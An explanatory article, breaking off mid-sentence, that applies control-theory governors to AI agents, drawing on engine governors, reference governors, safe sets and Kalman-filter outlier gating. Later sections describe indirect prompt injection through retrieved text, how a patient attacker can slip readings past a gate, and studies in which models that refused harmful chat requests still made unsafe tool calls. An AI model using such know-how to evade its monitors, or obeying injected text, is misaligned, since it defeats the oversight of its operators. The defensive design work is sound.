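# Control-theoretic governors for autonomous AI agents: limiting perception, learning, planning and action

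## What a governor is and where it attaches to an AI agent

A governor is a controller that keeps some quantity in a machine within bounds while the machine goes on working. The best-known example is the centrifugal governor that James Watt adapted to the steam engine in 1788. Two weighted arms spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows too far, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Researchers now want to build the same kind of device in software around AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or spending money, as well as by producing text. The governed agent is the agent, or the part of it, that the governor acts on.

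In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity "nearly uniform" when the driving power or the resistance varies. He treated the motion of a governed machine as a steady motion plus a disturbance, which can grow steadily, shrink steadily, or oscillate with increasing or decreasing amplitude. A good governor makes the disturbance shrink, with or without oscillation. Maxwell noticed that inventors tended to focus on how their device was supposed to act and overlook the oscillations. His example was an adjustable governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. Increasing its power made the regulation faster, but beyond some point the governor began to oscillate and the main shaft to jerk.

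### One engine, with numbers

Suppose a mill engine should run at 100 revolutions per minute (rpm) and does so with its steam valve 60 percent open. Then some of the looms stop. If nobody touches the valve, the engine speeds up under the lighter load and settles at 120 rpm. Each percentage point of valve closure lowers the settling speed by 2 rpm.

Speed is the measured variable here, the quantity that determines how strongly the governor acts. The set point, the target value for that variable, is 100 rpm. The error is the difference between the measured speed and the set point, at first 20 rpm. Gain is the size of the correction per unit of error, so with a gain of 2, the governor closes the valve by 2 points for every rpm above the set point. The engine responds, and the governor measures the new speed and corrects again, in a cycle called a feedback loop.

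A proportional governor makes a correction equal to the gain times the present error. As the valve closes, the error shrinks and so does the correction, so the engine settles above 100 rpm. If e is the error that remains and K is the gain, then e = 20 − 2Ke, which gives e = 20/(1 + 2K). A gain of 2 leaves the engine at 104 rpm with the valve 8 points further closed, and a gain of 9.5 leaves it at 101. No finite gain reaches 100, because at zero error the governor would let the valve return to its old position and the speed would climb again. Maxwell derived the same lasting offset and thought devices that have it should be called "moderators", a definition that includes Watt's governor.

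Raising the gain is a poor way to reduce the shortfall because it can make the system unstable. In *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a proportional controller on a simple process and change the target by one unit. The output falls short by 0.5 at a gain of 1, by 0.33 at a gain of 2 and by 0.17 at a gain of 5, and it oscillates more at each higher gain. At a gain of 8 the system is unstable.

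The usual remedy is an integral term, which responds to the sum of past errors. In the mill, an integral governor closes the valve a little further at each reading while the engine runs fast, and it leaves the valve where it is once the error reaches zero. That happens at 10 points of closure, which cancels the 20 rpm. Åström and Murray give a short general proof that if the system settles, the error must be zero. In a settled system the correction and the error are both constant, but a constant nonzero error would keep adding to the sum, so the correction would keep growing. The proof also holds for nonlinear processes, but it assumes that the system settles.

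Whether the mill engine settles depends on the gain, k. Suppose the governor waits for the engine to respond fully between speed readings, and at each reading closes the valve by a further k points per rpm of error. Each adjustment then multiplies the error by 1 − 2k, so changing k alone can produce all four of Maxwell's disturbances.

| Closure added per rpm of error (k) | Error at four successive readings, in rpm | Disturbance |
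|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (linkage fitted backwards) | 20, 30, 45, 67.5 | grows |
| 0.25 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | shrinks |
| 0.75 | 20, −10, 5, −2.5 | oscillates and shrinks |
| 1.25 | 20, −30, 45, −67.5 | oscillates and grows |

Damping is whatever makes successive corrections die away instead of swinging back and forth. To damp Jenkin's governor, Maxwell suggested hanging one of its weights in a thick liquid, which resists quick movement, and he worked out how much resistance a given strength of brake requires. Delay is the time, or the number of steps, between a change and the correction for it. In the table, the delay is one reading. With a longer delay, a gain that was safe can produce growing swings.

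A governor saturates when it cannot increase its correction any further. A valve cannot open beyond 100 percent, and in both of the growing rows the next correction would require that. A governor's authority is the largest change it can force on the governed agent. Integral governors handle saturation badly unless the designer allows for it. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that full throttle is barely enough. While the throttle is at its limit, the sum of errors keeps growing. When the car is back at the right speed, 20 seconds after reaching the hill, the controller is still commanding full throttle, and the car overshoots for roughly another 15 seconds. Engineers call this windup. They prevent it by feeding the difference between the commanded and actual throttle back into the sum.

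Hysteresis means using one threshold to start an intervention and a different one to end it. If an extra brake on an engine both engaged and released at 105 rpm, it would switch on and off repeatedly as the speed varied between 104.9 and 105.1 rpm. Releasing the brake at 102 rpm instead prevents this.

### Governors and switches

An engine governor is set to maintain a particular speed, but for an agent a ceiling is often enough, such as spending no more than 500 dollars a day. This kind of governor does nothing while the measured value is within the allowed range, and applies a stronger correction the further the value goes outside it.

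Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a governor that works inside a language model. Its sensor is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. The weights are chosen so that the sum tracks a feature such as negative sentiment. The controller leaves the activations unchanged while the reading is within an allowed band, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings the reading back to the nearest edge. On the model Llama-3-8B, this reduced negativity while the text stayed about as natural as before. On a simulated robot, it slowed the movements without reducing task success. The mathematical guarantee covers only the reading, so if the weighted sum is a poor measure of negativity, the controller will keep the wrong quantity within the band.

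A switch either lets the agent run or stops it. Steam turbines have both a governor and a switch. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, a turbine's protection system is entirely separate from its control system and includes a mechanical trip that shuts the turbine down at 10 percent above its maximum continuous speed. In the mill, the governor would work around 100 rpm and the trip would cut off the steam at 110. The looms keep running after the governor acts, but a trip leaves them idle until somebody restarts the engine.

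A governor might cut a software agent's allowance from sixty commands an hour to ten, whereas a switch would revoke its password. The difference is partly one of degree, because a governor set severely enough stops the agent as surely as a switch does. Some evidence suggests that the graded approach works better. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, reviews research on guardrails, the checks that developers put around a model's behaviour. It reports that designs that feed the result of a safety check back into the agent's planning outperform filters that only allow or block. This summary of other people's experiments is a reason to take governors seriously, but switches are still necessary because governors can fail, which is why a turbine also has a trip that shuts it down.

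### The parts of an agent

A language-model agent might look after a company's web servers. It reads logs, support tickets and web pages. It keeps notes, and its developer retrains it every month on records of its work. Given a job, it drafts a plan and carries it out by calling tools such as a command line, a deployment system and an account with a cloud provider. Each result goes into its context, the text from which the model produces its next action, so the agent and the world form a feedback loop even without a governor.

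Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, break any control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Those correspond to an agent's perception, planning and action. An agent that changes with experience needs a fourth part, learning, and all four use resources. A governor can attach to any of them:

- On perception, it would bound how far new observations can move the agent's beliefs, so that one forged log entry does not convince it that every server is under attack.
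- On learning, it would bound how fast and how far retraining or new memories change the way the agent behaves.
- On planning, it would bound how hard the agent searches for the best plan and how far ahead it looks.
- On action, it would bound what the agent does at the moment of execution, for instance how many servers one command may touch.
- On resource use, it would bound the computing power, money and number of tool calls that the other four governed parts of the work consume.

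A governor can also adjust the target an agent is given, in which case control engineers call it a reference governor. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the classical version, which takes the operator's desired target, predicts how the system would respond if a candidate target stayed fixed for some time, and passes on only a target whose predicted response stays within the limits. If the company wanted its server bill cut by 40 percent, a reference governor might first give the agent a target of 10 percent. Engineers have usable equations for predicting how a motor will respond, but they mostly lack them for a language-model agent working on live servers.

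Where a governor attaches also determines what it can read. A governor between the agent and its tools can read the agent's commands but not the computation behind them. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this the hardest level to control, and they would make a controller there the last line of defence, because the model has finished computing by the time the controller acts. *Gubernaut* (2026), which presents a controller for conversational agents, argues against using a second language model as the governor, because it would inherit the weaknesses of the model it governs. *Gubernaut* therefore uses a fixed rule to decide the correction. A language model still supplies the readings on which the rule operates, so the fixed rule reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

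### Control theory in AI alignment

The idea of governing AI agents in this way has no single founding text. People have assembled it from nineteenth-century mechanics, twentieth-century control engineering, machine learning and AI safety, often without much reference to one another. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed joining the safety methods of control engineering to generative AI. A forum post, *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, came to feedback from another direction: if agents keep learning after release, a single round of safety training at the start cannot be enough, and somebody has to keep correcting them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving AI systems.)

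*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper, makes the most explicit case for using control theory in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier sees two gaps in alignment research. The first is in formalisation, because much of the work consists of observations about particular models, which makes it hard to compare methods or to know whether a result will carry over to the next model. The second is in coordination, because researchers intervene at every level from computer chips to legislation with no shared account of how these controls affect one another.

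Perrier proposes the Alignment Control Stack to address the second gap. It has ten layers, each with its own measurements and controls. The lowest four are hardware, system software, the programming framework and the model's architecture. Next come training, the model's outward behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The top three are safety and alignment methods, groups of interacting agents, and society. Effects run in both directions. A badly built data pipeline at the training layer can undermine a good output filter above it, and harm to society may require new training data.

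Many of the controls in the stack are ordinary engineering, and they include both governors and switches. Gradient clipping is a governor. When a proposed change to the model during training exceeds a fixed size, the software shrinks the change to that size, keeps its direction, and continues training. An output filter that substitutes a safe reply when a harm score crosses a threshold is a switch on that reply, because it has no intermediate settings. The stack has no layer for an agent's perception or planning. It helps an engineer find where a control sits in the machinery, but the division into perception, learning, planning and action is a better guide to what the control limits.

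The paper is less convincing on formalisation. Perrier works through an example in which training adjusts a model's parameters, a safety score depends on those parameters, and standard theory yields the best correction. The example assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the parameters, with known coefficients and well-behaved noise. No one can write down such a sum for a real language model. To the objection that these systems are too large and irregular for control theory, Perrier replies that whole branches of the field deal with uncertainty and that approximate models can still give useful bounds.

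Amo Alonso and Pavone seem to have a better answer, which is that engineers never fully worked out the behaviour of a jet engine or a chemical reactor either. They found a few quantities that mattered, measured them while the machine ran, and corrected them. This is a good argument for trying governors on AI agents, but the comparison understates the difficulty. Engine speed is easy to measure and is what the engineer cares about, whereas "negativity" or "risk" in an agent is an estimate that the agent may learn to influence.

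The theory is also incomplete on stability, the point that mattered most to Maxwell. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) models memory, learning, interaction and tool use in one feedback loop, but leaves to future work the conditions under which such a loop stays stable while the agent adapts or its objective changes.

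## Specifying a limit: what to measure, where the bound lies and how to approach it

To specify a governor's limit, an engineer chooses a variable to measure that stands for the harm, a bound on that variable, and how the governor should respond as the variable nears the bound. A mistake in any of these choices can make the governor useless. For the agent that looks after web servers, the harm might be an outage. The engineer could measure the share of servers that are down, set the bound at 20 percent, and let the agent restart fewer servers at a time as the share rises.

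### What to measure

Governors usually measure a proxy for harm, because an outage or a leak can be measured only after it has happened. The most common mistake is to choose a proxy that tracks the harm in normal operation but not in an emergency.

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had no gauge for the water level over its reactor core. The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so the staff relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the two levels diverged on March 28, 1979. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed, and cooling water escaped as steam. The pressurizer still looked full enough. When emergency cooling water threatened to fill it completely, the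 operators cut the flow, as a governor built to keep the pressurizer level within bounds would have done. The core then overheated and partly melted.

A common proxy for a language model's safe behaviour is how often it refuses harmful requests in conversation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available, such as one that starts a wire transfer. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused 75 and 76 percent of requests in chat, but 52 and 23 percent of those refused requests led to unsafe tool calls, so their refusal rates were no guide to which model was safer. The tool versions of the requests named the tools explicitly, which may explain some of the gap between chat and tool use. However,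 *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same gap with plain harmful requests, and it cites earlier work that found it in frontier models.

The obvious fix is to measure the tool calls. Gupta and colleagues did this with 20 fixed rules, some of which flag calls that lack an approval ticket. The rules also flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs. A low count of unsafe calls can also mislead. Command R made the fewest, but it used a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

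A variable that predicts harm can also be the wrong one to correct. In each of five models, Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activations associated with refusal, and a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool. The pattern could serve as a warning, but a governor that strengthened it would work mostly by stopping the model from using tools.

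An engineer can check for a bad proxy in advance by asking how the harm could occur while the reading stayed normal. At Three Mile Island, one way was a leak at the top of the pressurizer. The question is harder to answer when the agent learns to change the reading itself.

### Where the bound lies

A governor has to act before the system reaches the point of failure, so the bound that triggers it should lie short of that point. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the federal rule on what a US reactor licence must contain, requires a safety limit on each variable that protects the barriers against a release of radioactivity, and a separate setting at which automatic protection starts. That setting must leave enough room to correct the problem before the variable reaches the limit. The room needed depends on how fast the variable can move and how fast the protection works.

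Suppose a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 50 kilometres per hour. It has not hit anything, so it still satisfies a rule against collisions, but it can no longer stop in time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance d, at a deceleration a, is √(2ad). At one metre from the wall, that is 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres per hour. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) derive the same curve in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* and call the states beyond it inevitable collision states.

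The safe set contains every state from which some available course of action will keep the system within all its limits from then on. A car one metre from a wall can still stop at 10 kilometres per hour but not at 50, so it is in the safe set only at the lower speed. Its margin, the distance from the present state to the nearest violation, is one metre in both cases, so a governor cannot decide whether to act from the margin alone. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a rule against failing at each step can eventually become impossible to satisfy. A governor therefore has to keep the system inside the safe set.

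The safe set depends on the governor's authority and delay as well as on the wall. If the brakes are half as strong, the highest safe speed one metre from the wall falls from 14 to 10 kilometres per hour. With the original brakes and a half-second delay before they take effect, it falls to 6.

Agents can get into similar positions without moving fast. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for language-model agents, gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but after the move the agent is one routine step away from a leak. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) considers a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A robot that has been away for nine minutes has not yet broken the rule, but it will if the kitchen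 is two minutes away and it cannot turn the stove off remotely or call for help.

Engineers can seldom write down the whole safe set of a complicated system, but they can often test one state at a time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a test that simulates the fallback action, which the system takes when the governor disallows its proposed action. For the car, the fallback is full braking. If the simulated car comes to rest before the wall, its present state is safe. Engineers must choose the fallback carefully, because stopping is not always safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling. A software agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave things worse than if it had finished.

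### How to respond near the bound

The crudest response has two settings, allow and refuse. Softer responses preserve more of the agent's work but can be less safe. Wang and colleagues built a monitor that uses past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to stay safe from its present state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept task completion at 80 percent of its usual level. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Part of the difference is probably that an agent can carry on after a new prompt.

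A reference governor adjusts the target itself, which gives a graded response that the system cannot ignore. At step t, r(t) is the requested target, v(t) is the target that the governor passes on, and x(t) is the state of the system. Kolmanovsky and Li, in *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors*, give the simplest version, the scalar reference governor:

v(t) = v(t−1) + k(t)(r(t) − v(t−1))

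Here k(t) is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the pair of state and command v(t) in the safe set. A pair is safe if holding that command constant forever, starting from that state, would never break a limit. The governor passes the whole request when k(t) is 1, repeats the last command when it is 0, and moves part of the way from the last command toward the request when it is in between.

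The governor can always safely repeat its last command. It chose that command because the system could follow it indefinitely without breaking a limit, and this is still true one step later. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) explains that the designer therefore needs only one safe command at the start to ensure that one exists at every later step. An early version did not use the previous command. It passed on a fraction of the request, v(t) = k(t)r(t), and *Reference and Command Governors* (Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano, 2014) reports that engineers abandoned it because it could oscillate.

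When there are several targets, such as a temperature and a pressure, the scalar governor moves each one the same fraction of the way to its requested value. A command governor instead picks the safe combination closest to the request. It can respond faster, but it must solve a larger optimisation problem at every step.

The safe set is easiest to compute with a linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command. The designer assumes that the command stays fixed and predicts the output at each future step. Each prediction is also a weighted sum of the present state and the command, so the requirement that it stay within a limit is a single inequality. The list of inequalities would be endless, but the output of a stable system settles under a fixed command. If the designer also requires the final value to lie slightly inside the limit, the inequalities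 beyond some step are redundant and can be dropped. The designer compiles this list in advance. When the system runs, the state and the last command are known, so each inequality sets an upper bound on k(t), and the governor uses the smallest of these bounds.

Kolmanovsky and colleagues needed 36 inequalities for an example in which a controller pushes an object along a line, with both the speed and the push limited to 0.1. Without a governor, a request to move to 0.5 produced a speed of about 0.2 and a push of about 0.46. With a governor, the object moved more slowly and stayed within both limits, and the governor eventually passed the full request. The limits in this example form a simple region without holes. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026) extends the method to more complicated regions built by joining simple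 ones.

### A request granted in seven steps

Suppose the server agent asks an ordinary scaling program for 400 servers, and half of the servers still missing come online in each step. Let x be the number of servers running and v the target that the governor passes to the program, both in hundreds. Then x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(v(t) − x(t)). Servers that are starting all read from one database, which can handle 100 at a time, so the limit is that v − x is at most 1. The request is 4, and both x and v start at 0.

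If the target stays fixed, the gap between v and x halves at every step, so a gap of 1 or less never grows. The safe set is therefore every pair of x and v that satisfies the limit now. The car was different because its speed carried it on towards the wall. At each step, the governor can raise the target to x + 1.

| Step | Running before the step (x) | Fraction of the remaining request (k) | Target passed on (v) |
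|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The governor grants the whole request on the seventh step, and the gap is never more than 1. A rule that rejects unsafe requests would reject this one at the start, because the gap would be 4. The target would stay at 0 and no servers would start, so every later attempt would fail in the same way. The agent could avoid this by splitting its request into small pieces, but that is the governor's job.

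Kolmanovsky and Li give a more realistic example, a simulated spacecraft that turns about one axis and has a flexible appendage. The limits are 90 degrees of rotation either way and, in the model's units, 0.01 on the bending of the appendage and 0.5 on the turning force. They gave the craft an aggressive controller so that it would turn quickly. Without the governor, the craft breaks its limits when the target jumps by a large angle. The governor updates the target every tenth of a second, which turns the jump into a ramp and keeps the craft within all three limits. They designed the governor from the same equations they simulated, with no disturbances, so the example demonstrates the method under ideal conditions.

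A simpler device is a filter that always changes the target gradually. In another simulation, Kolmanovsky and Li found that such a filter kept a system stable and within its limit, but also slowed it when there was no danger. One advantage is that the filter works without measuring the state.

### What the method assumes

Before adding a reference governor, the designer needs a model that predicts how the system will respond and a bound on the disturbances that can push it off course. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) also assumes an accurately measured state and a system that is already stable. If the disturbances are random and have no maximum size, according to Kolmanovsky and Li, the governor can keep the system within its limits only with a chosen probability, and it may sometimes find no acceptable command and have to hold the last one.

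Recent work reduces the need for a hand-written model. The governor in Nguyen (2026), *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty*, keeps every model that fits the recorded data and allows only commands that are safe under all of them. The system must still be stable, its coefficients must stay the same during and after recording, and someone must supply the bound on disturbances. The method guarantees that the system stays within its limits, but not that it reaches the requested target.

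Holding the last command is a dependable fallback only if the model's coefficients are fixed. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* describes a controller that re-estimates its model while the system runs, so a command that was safe to hold under the old estimate may be unsafe under the new one. The governor can then move the target further from the request than the last command. If no command looks safe, it picks one that keeps the predicted violation small. This worked on three simulated systems, but there is no proof that it keeps the limits in general.

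A language-model agent breaks nearly all of these assumptions. Engineers lack equations that predict its behaviour, and Baheri and Wei (2026) point out in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* that developers replace the model every few months, so a proof about one model is soon out of date. The agent's state is its whole transcript, which has no fixed size. Disturbances have no obvious bound, since one sentence hidden in a file can redirect the agent. No one has shown that the loop is stable.

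Baheri and Wei avoid much of this by modelling the agent's environment, because a file system responds to a delete command in the same way whichever model issued it. They describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has confirmation for a change. From logs, they estimate how each type of tool call changes those facts, and they assume the worst where the logs contain little data. The resulting filter has an upper bound on the chance of irreversible harm during a task, whichever model controls the agent. They tested it in a file-system sandbox with seven controllers, six of them small language models, and attacked some of the runs with hidden instructions. The worst controller ended 85 percent of its runs unsafely without the filter, while none of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended unsafely.

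The filter has a safe set but no graded response, since it either permits a call or blocks it. Even so, letting the agent try again after a blocked call raised one model's success rate from 3 to 39 percent, because the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

The bound holds only if the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs flagged 4 of the 7 combinations of state and action that it could check. Such a test can reveal missing facts, but passing it does not prove that the list is complete. Baheri and Wei also assume that the agent can always stop safely, which would be false in the middle of a database move.

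Engineers can avoid some of these problems by choosing where to put the language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds the best balance of guarantees and capability where the model only adjusts a conventional controller's settings, and the weakest guarantees where it issues actions directly. In the server example, which uses the safer arrangement, the agent requests a number of servers and an ordinary program starts them, so the governor needs a model of how servers start but not of the agent.

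## Limiting how far new observations can move the agent's beliefs

In October 2016 a brief burst of bad data from one sensor led to the loss of the European Space Agency's Mars lander Schiaparelli. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander rotated faster under its parachute than its rotation sensor could measure. According to the inquiry's timeline, which West East Space reprints, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. As a result, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was off by about 165 degrees. From that estimate and the radar's distance readings, it calculated that the lander was below ground. It released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander fell from 3.7 kilometres.

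The software compared its sensors, and the check failed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, because it could not land without it. No onboard check tested the orientation estimate or rejected a negative altitude as impossible. The parachute and thruster logic worked as designed but acted on a false belief, and governors on an agent's planning and actions can fail in the same way.

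### Prediction plus gain times surprise

Navigation software usually maintains its estimates with a Kalman filter or a variant of one. At each step the filter predicts the next reading and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the innovation, but "surprise" is a good plain word for it. The filter then corrects itself:

new estimate = prediction + gain × surprise

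When the sensor measures the estimated quantity directly, the gain is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. An uncertain prediction or a precise sensor gives a high gain. If P and R are both 2, the gain is 0.5, and the surprise has a variance of P + R = 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, note that the Kalman filter update is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise but is known to be vulnerable to outliers. The correction is proportional to the difference between the observation and the filter's prediction, so an extreme reading causes a large correction.

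Suppose the prediction is 50 and the reading is 57, a surprise of 7. In normal operation, 95 percent of surprises lie within 3.92 of zero (1.96 standard deviations), and an engineer can use that figure as a gate. One rule accepts every reading, another rejects any reading whose surprise exceeds the gate, and a third clips larger surprises to the gate, treating 7 as 3.92. The table shows each rule's estimate after one or more readings of 57, with the gain and the gate fixed. The last column shows the effect of a single reading of 1,000.

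| Rule | One reading of 57 | Two | Three | Four | One reading of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 53.5 | 55.25 | 56.13 | 56.56 | 525 |
| Reject | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Clip | 51.96 | 53.92 | 55.46 | 56.23 | 51.96 |

If the 57 was a glitch, rejecting it is best. If the world has really changed to 57, the rejecting rule stays at 50 forever, while the clipping rule lags the rule that accepts everything by only about one reading. Clipping is a governor because it limits how far each reading can move the estimate, whereas rejecting uses a reading in full or not at all.

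Yang and Boyd simulated a vehicle whose position sensor gave a very noisy reading a tenth of the time. Clipping reduced the error by 25 percent compared with the ordinary filter, and a second version that also allowed for sudden jolts to the vehicle reduced it by 30 percent. In a simulated chain of chemical reactors, the reductions were 36 and 49 percent. Without the outliers, the second version did 7 percent worse than the ordinary filter on the vehicle and 15 percent worse on the reactors, because it clipped some genuine surprises.

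### When the surprise persists

A properly built rejecting filter eventually responds to a real change. Each time it rejects a reading, its estimate gets older, so P grows and the gate widens. In the example, the gain stays at 0.5 in normal operation, which implies that P grows by 1 at each step without a correction. The gate then reaches 7 at the tenth reading, and the filter accepts 57. If the designer has configured the filter for a world that hardly changes, the wait is much longer.

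Drone autopilots also use a timer. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a filter that ignores satellite positions beyond the gate, but resets its position estimate to the satellite position if the disagreement lasts about 7 seconds. Anyone who can forge the satellite signal for long enough can therefore set the drone's position estimate. Operators can choose clipping instead, which helps when poor sensors would otherwise leave the drone without navigation, but makes the filter more susceptible to satellite glitches. PX4, another autopilot, has a mode that avoids resetting to the satellite position while other sensors can still supply an estimate.

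*Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers* (Fang, Haile and Wang, 2019) argues that a fixed clipping bound is hard to choose and will either clip good readings or let moderate outliers through. The paper's adaptive bound shrinks rapidly when surprises become unusually large, which protected a simulated robot against long-lasting satellite errors. The widening gate instead becomes more permissive over time. A long run of surprises can mean a broken sensor or a changed world, and readings from that sensor alone can't distinguish the two. The designer has to decide which is more likely and which mistake would do more harm.

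Engineers can also tighten a gate by accident if they estimate the noise only from accepted readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this makes the noise look smaller than it is, because the largest surprises are missing from the sample. With the 95 percent gate in the example, the standard deviation would appear to be 1.74 instead of 2. A gate reset to match would reject about 9 percent of good readings instead of 5, and the next estimate would be smaller still. The paper's remedy is to divide the estimate by the known shrinkage factor.

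Neither clipping nor rejecting stops a patient attacker. An attacker who keeps every reading 3.9 above the current prediction passes the gate each time and moves the estimate by 1.95 per step. The gate limits how fast the estimate moves, but over enough steps the attacker can move it any distance.

### Smoothing, inflating the noise and voting

The simplest alternative to a gate is to lower the gain, which smooths the estimate. At a gain of 0.1, one reading of 57 moves the estimate by only 0.7. But if the true value changes to 57, the estimate takes 19 readings to come within 1 of it, compared with 3 at a gain of 0.5. Smoothing also doesn't limit how far a single reading can move the estimate, since a reading of 1,000 would still move it by 95. Too little smoothing is dangerous too. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 kept changing its classification of her.

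A filter can also treat a surprising reading as a noisy one. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) multiplies the assumed sensor noise by the ratio of the squared surprise to its threshold whenever that ratio exceeds 1. In the example, this raises R from 2 to about 6.4 and lowers the gain to 0.24, giving an estimate of 51.67. The largest possible shift is 1.96, as with clipping, but beyond that point a more extreme reading moves the estimate less. A reading of 1,000 would move it by less than 0.02. This protects well against faulty readings, but it makes the filter very slow to follow a large real change.

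Redundant sensors can provide evidence of a fault that a single sensor cannot. If three sensors read 50, 51 and 57, their average is 52.7 and their median is 51. If the faulty third sensor read 1,000 instead of 57, the median would still be 51. PX4 can run several filters on different combinations of sensors. With three or more motion sensors, it uses a median to isolate a faulty one faster.

Voting needs a careful rule for when sensors disagree. The Airbus A330 has three sources for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, whereas the system behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes acted on one. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why three were not enough on Qantas flight 72 in October 2008. The flight computers normally averaged the first two values, but if either deviated from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. On flight 72,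 one unit produced false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, a pattern the rule could not handle, and the computers pitched the nose down. This was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

Voting also assumes that the voters fail independently, which is a poor assumption for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using more accurate models does not solve the problem. Even a very large committee keeps some error if its members' mistakes are positively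 correlated, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). To check a suspicious log entry, an agent would do better to query another instrument, such as the network monitor, than to show the entry to another model.

### Passing the error bound downstream

Some error always remains, and later governors can allow for it if the perception system reports how large it may be. The car in the previous section could safely travel at 14 kilometres per hour when it was one metre from a wall. If its distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the wall may be only half a metre away, and the safe speed falls to 10.

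Measurement-robust barrier functions apply this reasoning to moving machines. A barrier function is a number computed from the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may choose only actions that keep the number from falling too fast as it nears zero. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) adds a margin for errors in the estimated state, and tests the method in simulation and on a Segway that located itself with a stereo camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that setting its robustness terms too high makes the controller react drastically to tiny changes in the estimate and reduces the error it can provably tolerate.

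Conformal prediction is a simple way to get the error bound from past records. An engineer collects 99 cases in which the truth later became known, sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. If a new case is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its error will stay within the bound with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever the shape of the error distribution. This guarantee no longer applies when an attacker chooses the new case.

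### When the observations are text

A language-model agent's observations are mostly text, which can contain instructions as well as facts. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or log that the agent will read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that retrieving material is useless unless it influences the answer. The governor therefore has to limit the influence of outside text without eliminating it.

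One way is to set limits by source. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends labelling retrieved text as untrusted data and keeping it apart from instructions. For the agent that looks after web servers, an engineer might set these limits:

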